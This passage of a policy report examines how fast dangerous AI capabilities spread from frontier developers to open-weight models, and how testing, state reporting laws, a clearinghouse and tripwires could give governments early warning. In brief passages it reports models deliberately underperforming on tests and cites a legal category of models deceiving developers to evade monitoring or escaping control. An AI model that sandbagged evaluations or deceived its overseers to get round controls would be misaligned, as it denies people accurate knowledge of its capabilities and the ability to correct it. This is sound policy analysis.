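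Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into periods and find that the time needed to catch up roughly halves in each. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, the models that began the period of AI agents. Six months is about 70 percent of 8.5, so whether the time halved depends on which of these two models is used.

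On the 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's average also rose slightly, from three months to four. Most of the results that show the gap closing quickly come from public tests, so part of the apparent catching up may be better preparation for those tests.

Computer security is an exception, with a narrower gap between open-weight models and the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports the government institute's own tests, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lag is four months on short tasks that each need one skill and seven on long simulated attacks on a network. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found a smaller gap in hacking. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, matched a four-month-old closed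 model in hacking and a six-month-old one in general ability.

For early warning, a planner might assume that hacking skills stay with one developer for four months and general ability for eight. The shorter figure is safer for a skill that criminals want, because preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early.

### The months before release

All these gaps are measured between public releases, so they exclude the time each developer had its model before releasing it. For GPT-4, that was about seven months. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026. If so, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, 114 days later. Both periods are longer than the 93-day gap that Raschka measured. It took 14 months from GPT-4's release, or about 21 months from the end of its training, for a Chinese model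 to surpass it.

The rival's model also spends time inside its company, so the time before a rival has the capability is

gap between releases + leader's internal time − rival's internal time.

Suppose the leader keeps its model internal for two months before releasing it, and the rival releases its own four months later, after keeping it internal for one month. The rival then has the capability five months after the leader. If the rival publishes its weights at release, everyone else has it six months after the leader. A government worried about competition between companies or countries should use the five-month figure, and one worried about criminals should use the six-month figure.

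This also means that the earlier calculation for Mythos Preview should not subtract the 42 days of internal use from AISI's gap, because AISI measured that gap between releases. Defenders who heard about Mythos Preview on 7 April could expect at least 35 days more than the median patching time, rather than a week less. Anyone told on 24 February would have had another 42 days.

### Working out the warning time

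In the simplest case, a developer keeps a model internal for two months and open-weight models match it four months after its release, so the spread lag is six months. An observer who learns of the capability immediately has six months to act, while one who learns of it at release has four. Only the first observer could complete a response that takes five months in time.

Rediscovery can greatly shorten the warning time. If a developer keeps a model internal for ten months and a rival independently develops the same capability after eight, the announcement comes two months after the rival has it. The rival may not have announced anything either, so outsiders could believe the capability is new when two companies already have it.

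Both cases follow from one rule. Let I be the months a model stays internal, d the months others need to copy it after release, and a the months they would need to reach the same capability independently. The spread lag is the smaller of a and I + d. An observer who learns of the model at release therefore has a warning time equal to the smaller of a − I and d. The table assumes that d is four months and a is eight.

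| Months internal | Warning time if told at release | Warning time if told immediately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 6 | 2 months | 8 months |
| 8 | None | 8 months |
| 10 | 2 months too late | 8 months |

A developer can stay silent about a capability for up to four months without shortening the warning for an observer who learns of it at release, because others can't start copying it until then. Each further month of silence shortens that warning by a month. An observer who learns of the capability immediately gets more warning the longer the release is delayed, up to the point when another developer would rediscover the capability independently. Developers could therefore give governments the most time by reporting a capability early and releasing the model late, provided the report does not leak and start a race.

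OpenAI's reasoning method fits this rule fairly well. The company had the method at least ten months before it released o1, and Raschka calculates that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, caught up with o1 130 days after the release. An observer told about the method in November 2023 would have had about 14 months' warning before DeepSeek-R1, while one who learned of it from the release had just over four. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, which suggests that OpenAI's lead ended because others copied the method rather than rediscovered it. The 14 months may be too high, though, because a method that worked in the laboratory in November was not yet a model as good as o1.

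Mythos Preview is a harder test because its hacking skill was such a large advance on earlier models. AISI warned that the gap it had measured does not predict how soon open-weight models will reproduce that advance. If the gap held, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's hacking skill between early August and early November 2026.

Kimi K3 came out in July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement. In tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it completed the 32-step network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the most capable closed models succeeded in 6 or 7. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious kind of break-in. The leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. A criminal could already get some of the capability, but not the most dangerous part.

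In August, GLM-5.3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 at finding known flaws but lower at turning flaws into attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 29 October, nearly seven months after the Mythos announcement, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. It used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. This is easier than finding a flaw unaided, because the fix shows where to look, but it means attackers can start work on a flaw before users can install the update.

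## Tests and reports that do not wait for publication

A government has the most time to prepare if it learns of a capability before the developer releases the model. It could learn of it from outside testers, legally required reports, or a private clearinghouse for warnings. Developers can also commit in advance to take precautions once a model has a particular capability. How much warning each of these gives depends on what triggers it. For example, a report required only after an accident comes too late to help prevent that accident.

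### Outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of tests on more than 30 advanced AI systems, starting in November 2023. In early 2024 models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by 2025 they completed half. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could do hacking tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. When non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory, the odds that the instructions were workable were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet.

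The British government could learn of such results as soon as AISI had them, but everyone else had to wait for the report, AISI's first public analysis of these trends. The report pools results from many models and leaves out details of the riskiest tasks, so readers still can't tell which company's models had which capability, or when.

AISI can download an open-weight model at any time, but it needs the developer's agreement to test an internal one. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) pointed out that all such testing was then voluntary and that leading developers usually gave outsiders little time for it. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 before release, for instance, it had far fewer resources than its own example protocol called for.

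Even a thorough test can miss a skill. In late 2024, adding the best available software for planning and using tools raised models' average success on one programming benchmark by almost 40 percent. A test run before such software exists will underestimate what users can later do with the model. Models can also do badly on purpose. AISI found that models sometimes managed this when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Bova and colleagues cite tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies AI deception, in which models underperformed strategically, though the researchers had given them goals that made this useful.

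### How testing effort affects the delay

Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model to show how late testers will notice a dangerous capability. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10. An AI system's true level, y, rises as the technology improves. Testers estimate y from the most dangerous thing they have seen the system do in any test, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

The other important variable is test sensitivity, r, which measures how well the tests cover each level of danger. Suppose a government wants to know when a system passes a threshold y*. If sensitivity is the same at every level, the chance that testers have still not noticed is

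e^(−r(y − y*)).

When the system is one unit past the threshold, testers with a sensitivity of 2 have a 14 percent chance of having missed it, while testers with a sensitivity of 0.5 have a 61 percent chance.

Bova and colleagues compare two testing programmes, one four times as sensitive as the other. If danger rises by one unit per time step, the more sensitive programme detects the crossing of a danger threshold half a step late on average and the other a step and a half late, which matches their results. If a step lasts two months, the delays are one month and three months. The longer delay would take up most of the four-month gap between closed and open-weight models in hacking.

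The results get much worse if testers run out of hard tests. Suppose the threshold is at level 5 and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has paid for tests of more dangerous skills. The weaker programme has a 40 percent chance of never detecting the crossing, up from just under 10 percent. If the threshold itself lies in the low-sensitivity range, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time. Testers therefore need hard tests before any system can pass them. But if they spend their whole budget on hard tests, they will see no trend towards the threshold and have no time to prepare.

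In Bova and colleagues' simulation, competition makes this worse. Developers rushing to release spend less on new tests, but the old tests keep working for a while, and the estimates even improve. Then the systems become too capable for the old tests, and the error jumps. A long record of accurate testing is therefore weak evidence that the next model's tests will be accurate.

The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues tried to work out how to measure sensitivity from real evaluations and concluded that it would be difficult. They also assumed that tests never raise false alarms. Still, the basic result should hold widely, because a test cannot detect anything until someone has built it.

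### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

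Whether this gives early warning depends on what counts as an incident. The statute, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
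- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The list of reportable incidents does not include new capabilities. A developer whose model becomes able to design a dangerous virus has no incident to report as long as nobody is hurt and the model does not deceive the developer. Even theft of that model is not an incident until it causes harm, although theft can spread a capability in a day.

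Legislators seem to have wanted more than this. The statute's opening findings describe incident reports as a way for the government to respond if advanced capabilities emerge. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

Two other duties can reveal a capability sooner. The first requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it deploys a new model. Giving the model to outside evaluators does not count as deployment, but Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations probably did, because they were using the model rather than evaluating it.

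The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. This is the only part of SB 53 that regularly covers models the public has not seen. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. If assessments finish at random times, the average delay between finishing one and sending its summary is about six weeks under the three-month schedule.

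A dangerous capability could still be missing from the summary. The duty covers only assessments the developer has made. SB 53 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing such risks, but the developer writes the framework. The summary also covers only risks from internal use. A model that could help an amateur make a weapon may pose little risk while only the company's staff can use it, so an honest summary might barely mention the capability that would be most dangerous after release.

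New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text from the New York State Assembly (2026) defines an incident in almost the same way, so the act does not require developers to report a new capability either. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* emphasises that developers must report incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. The 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The shorter deadline is a real improvement for responding to an accident, but it does not help a government learn about the capability beforehand.

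For early warning, New York's rules on internal-use summaries matter more. In New York, a developer needs the agreement of a new state office to depart from the standard three-month schedule, while in California it only has to notify the state. The New York office may also share the summaries with other parts of government. California's law expressly allows officials to share incident reports and reports from employees, but that provision does not mention the summaries. If only California receives a summary, the federal agencies that would have to respond may not see it.

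### A clearinghouse for capabilities

The clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would fill the gap that both laws leave, because a report would start with a capability rather than an injury. It would cover dual-use capabilities, which could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders. A developer, government tester or independent researcher who found evidence of such a capability in a model would send it to a coordinator. The coordinator would decide how serious it is and pass serious reports to a working group of the US agencies responsible for that kind of danger.

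O'Brien and colleagues give two examples of how this might work. In one, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at hacking, and works with the government to use that skill to protect critical infrastructure first. In the other, somebody improves an open-source biological design tool, making it much better at designing pathogens. The state laws would probably not cover the second case, because a specialised biology tool is not a general-purpose model and may need far less computing power than the legal threshold.

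The proposal's weakest point is deciding what to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, unprompted, that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company might report everything because it fears punishment for silence, or nothing because it doubts its legal protection. Too many reports could overwhelm the coordinator, as happened to the maintainers who received Anthropic's reports of software flaws.

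O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommended a common system for ranking reports by urgency and a lead agency for each kind of danger. When they wrote in 2024, nobody in the US government was clearly responsible for newer dangers, such as models that deceive people or act on their own. A report about such a model could have reached the coordinator quickly and then gone no further.

### Tripwires

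Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tries to make the definitions more precise. A tripwire is a capability so dangerous that a developer promises in advance to have certain protections in place once a model has it, and to delay development or release if it doesn't have them. Karnofsky suggests six:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
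- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening the hacking operations of a state with moderate resources
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws
- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it.

Karnofsky chose capabilities that might appear fairly soon and would be hard to make safe. Each also had to have a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Fraud does not qualify, because banks could respond to early cases before the losses became that large.

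Each tripwire comes with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is realistic to run. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as producing one. Such a test is slow and expensive, so developers would normally use cheaper tests of skills that the full task requires. A model that fails the cheaper tests is very unlikely to pass the limit eval. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in practice, but developers would have no better test, so Karnofsky thinks they should act as if the model were dangerous.

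Karnofsky deliberately left aside transparency and enforcement, so a developer could cross a tripwire and strengthen its security without telling outsiders. Agreeing on the tripwires beforehand can still shorten the response time, because a government that knows which six capabilities to expect can prepare before any model has them.

AI research is the hardest of the six for outsiders to watch, because a model can speed up research at its own company even if no customer ever uses it. Scientists from several countries have called for a ban on AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and help. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which draws on a workshop of 20 experts, says it was still unclear what counted as meaningful approval.

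### One capability, followed through every channel

Suppose a large developer's staff begin using a new model on 1 March 2027. On 15 March the company's own tests show that the model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. The company releases it on 1 June with safeguards against misuse. An open-weight model matches it eight months later, on 1 February 2028.

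Suppose also that the clearinghouse exists, that AISI gets access on 20 April and needs two weeks, and that the company finishes its assessment of internal use on 10 April. The company sends its summaries to both states at the end of each quarter. On 1 September it learns that somebody has used the model in an attack that killed more than 50 people.

| Channel | Who learns | Date in 2027 | Days until the open-weight model |
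|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire | Only the company | 15 March | 323 |
| Clearinghouse | Coordinator, then US agencies | 17 March | 321 |
| Testing by AISI | UK government | 4 May | 273 |
| Published risk summary | Everyone | 1 June | 245 |
| Internal-use summary | State offices | 30 June | 216 |
| New York incident report | State office | 4 September | 150 |
| California incident report | State office | 16 September | 138 |

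The state offices receive their confidential summary a month after the company tells the public. The company narrowly missed the March deadline, so its assessment waited for the next one. If it had finished ten days sooner, the offices would have known 62 days before the release.

Suppose DNA synthesis companies need 260 days to introduce stricter screening of orders. A warning through the clearinghouse leaves them 61 days to spare, and AISI's tests leave 13 if the UK government passes on the result immediately. The published summary comes 15 days too late.

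Those figures assume that the safeguards work until the open-weight model appears. AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, although some took much more effort to defeat than others. If criminals can get past the safeguards on the first day, the deadline is the release on 1 June. The clearinghouse then gives 76 days and AISI 28, and neither is enough. Only delaying the release, as a tripwire commitment would require, would provide the missing time. Tripwires are therefore most useful combined with a private report, because the response can start with the report and have time to finish before the release.

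### Will developers share a warning, and will anyone believe it?

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing" (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). A rival has reason to be suspicious, because a warning about a model's dangers also advertises its power and may persuade competitors to slow down.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyses this suspicion. In the model, two competing AI labs each have a private system that warns of danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

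The labs end up in what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Because they fear falling behind in the race, they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. As a simplified example, suppose each lab would lose 100 in a disaster, could prevent it by spending 2 on a safety project, and would lose another 18 to its rival if it paused alone for the project. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is above 20 percent. If both labs paused, neither would fall behind, so a risk above 2 percent would be enough. At a risk of 10 percent, both would be better off pausing together, but neither would gain by pausing alone.

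The paper's other main result is that showing the rival the evidence may not help, because a lab that selects its evidence to make a warning look more severe damages trust in all shared evidence. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a serious danger. A test gives an alarming result 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. One alarming result from an honest lab should raise the rival's estimate to 69 percent. But if the rival suspects that the lab ran five independent tests and showed only the most alarming, the same result should raise it to just 38 percent.

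If the rival ran the test itself and also got an alarming result, its estimate would rise from 38 to about 85 percent. This fits the paper's conclusion that a warning is most credible to a rival that can almost verify the evidence for itself.

This makes early warning less useful when the evidence comes from a model's behaviour, because a rival that can almost reproduce the evidence probably almost has the capability too. By the time it believes the warning, the spread lag is nearly over. An independent tester with access to the original model could check the evidence much sooner, so AISI and similar bodies could do more than inform their own governments. The paper also offers a procedure for scoring early warnings, including how well they resist manipulation. The procedure is based on a published argument that a particular system was not secretly working against its developers.

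The result depends on two labs wanting to win and no one having authority over them. A government can act on a warning without falling behind in the race, and it can make both labs pause at once. This removes the fear of falling behind that led to the high thresholds, provided the government trusts the evidence.

Ding instead assumes that everybody can verify the danger and that the warning contains nothing about how the AI works. The rival may still speed up, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects and it can infer from the warning that it is falling behind. A developer with a valuable lead loses the most when that happens, so it has the strongest reason to stay silent.

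In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of developers with dangerous findings are advanced, and the rival benefits from speeding up if at least 60 percent of the developers who issue warnings are advanced. If the rival sped up after every warning, advanced developers would mostly stop issuing them, and speeding up would no longer benefit the rival. It therefore speeds up after about 61 percent of warnings. Advanced developers report 18 percent of their dangerous findings, and the others report 28 percent.

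Paying developers to report their findings can raise the risk of an accident. With a larger reward in the same example, advanced developers report 33 percent of their findings and the others report 50 percent, but the rival now speeds up after every warning. The risk is then higher than if nobody could warn.

A confidential channel works much better, even if it reaches fewer defenders. When Ding adds one to the case with the smaller reward, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, but even that small chance of provocation leads some advanced developers to warn defenders privately instead. Both groups report nearly a third of their findings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. The numbers are invented and Ding assumes the channel never leaks, but the result supports O'Brien and colleagues' preference for private reports.

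Developers may not slow down even if they all believe a warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that a limited disaster would change little unless it also changed the rewards, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Developers who trust themselves more than their rivals might even speed up. Private channels are therefore useful mainly for reaching defenders and governments, who can act while the race continues.

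### Leaks, burdens and hidden work

Developers worry that reports will reveal their secrets. Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records laws and limit who may read the summaries. Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must say what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. A government preparing for a biological attack needs to know what a model can do and how soon others might have the same capability. A developer can usually explain both without revealing how it trained the model.

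These protections do not remove the risk. The rumour that prompted OpenAI to work on the Navier–Stokes problem contained no method. A leaked report could have the same effect, so a coordinator should collect only the detail the response requires and tell as few people as possible.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) suggests that all labs share their findings instead. In Gan's model of the takeoff, a period when AI progress becomes extremely fast, three racing labs get through it in 18 months, while a common limit on their research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings at once, the labs would slow to the 69-month pace without a limit, because no lab could get ahead by taking risks.

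The result depends on everybody taking part, since one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. OpenAI and Anthropic took a small step toward this when they published their loss curves within two weeks of each other. But publishing everything would also help criminals, so Gan's answer works better for measurements of progress than for instructions for a dangerous skill.

The complaint about burden applies less to the state laws than to the clearinghouse. Only companies with revenue above $500 million have to write safety frameworks and internal-use summaries, and a developer can publish the required risk assessments in the system card it may already produce. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build up evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. Under this light approach, the heavier duties may not cover dangerous models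 from smaller companies, as California's legislators acknowledged in the law itself.

The clearinghouse would put much of the burden on the people receiving reports. Karnofsky's tripwires could reduce that burden by limiting urgent reports to a few capabilities with agreed tests. The tests might be expensive, but only models that had already passed the cheaper tests would need the most expensive ones.

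The most serious objection to reporting duties is that they will make companies' work less visible. A company that has to summarise any assessment it makes can avoid writing an awkward summary by not making the assessment. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a company could also avoid it by keeping an internal model elsewhere. That would be harder with a public model, because the company would have to give up its New York customers.

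Fines alone are unlikely to prevent this. According to the California State Assembly, amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer in the earlier example stayed silent if private use was worth more than $5 million a month, so even a $3 million fine would be less than one month of silence is worth to it.

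Employees are a stronger check than written assessments, because they know what the model did even if the company never writes an assessment. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but the amendments removed that protection for contractors. If a company hired contractors to run its most sensitive tests, some of the best-informed people would be unprotected.

Governments could also reduce the risk of reporting honestly, as medical journals tried to do for outbreak data. A government could promise that a report will not by itself lead to a ban on the product. Such a promise would be hard to believe after the US government's sudden restrictions on Mythos and OpenAI's model in June 2026, and a government could not keep it for every danger. It could more safely promise to use the report to prepare defences first, and to tell the developer what evidence would justify a restriction.

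Ding recommends that an oversight body or outside evaluator also hold confidential, compulsory records of developers' tests. Comparing these records with the warnings a company chose to issue would show which findings it had withheld. They would have to include when the company ran each test and which planned tests it cancelled, because otherwise a company that stopped looking for dangerous capabilities would appear to have none.
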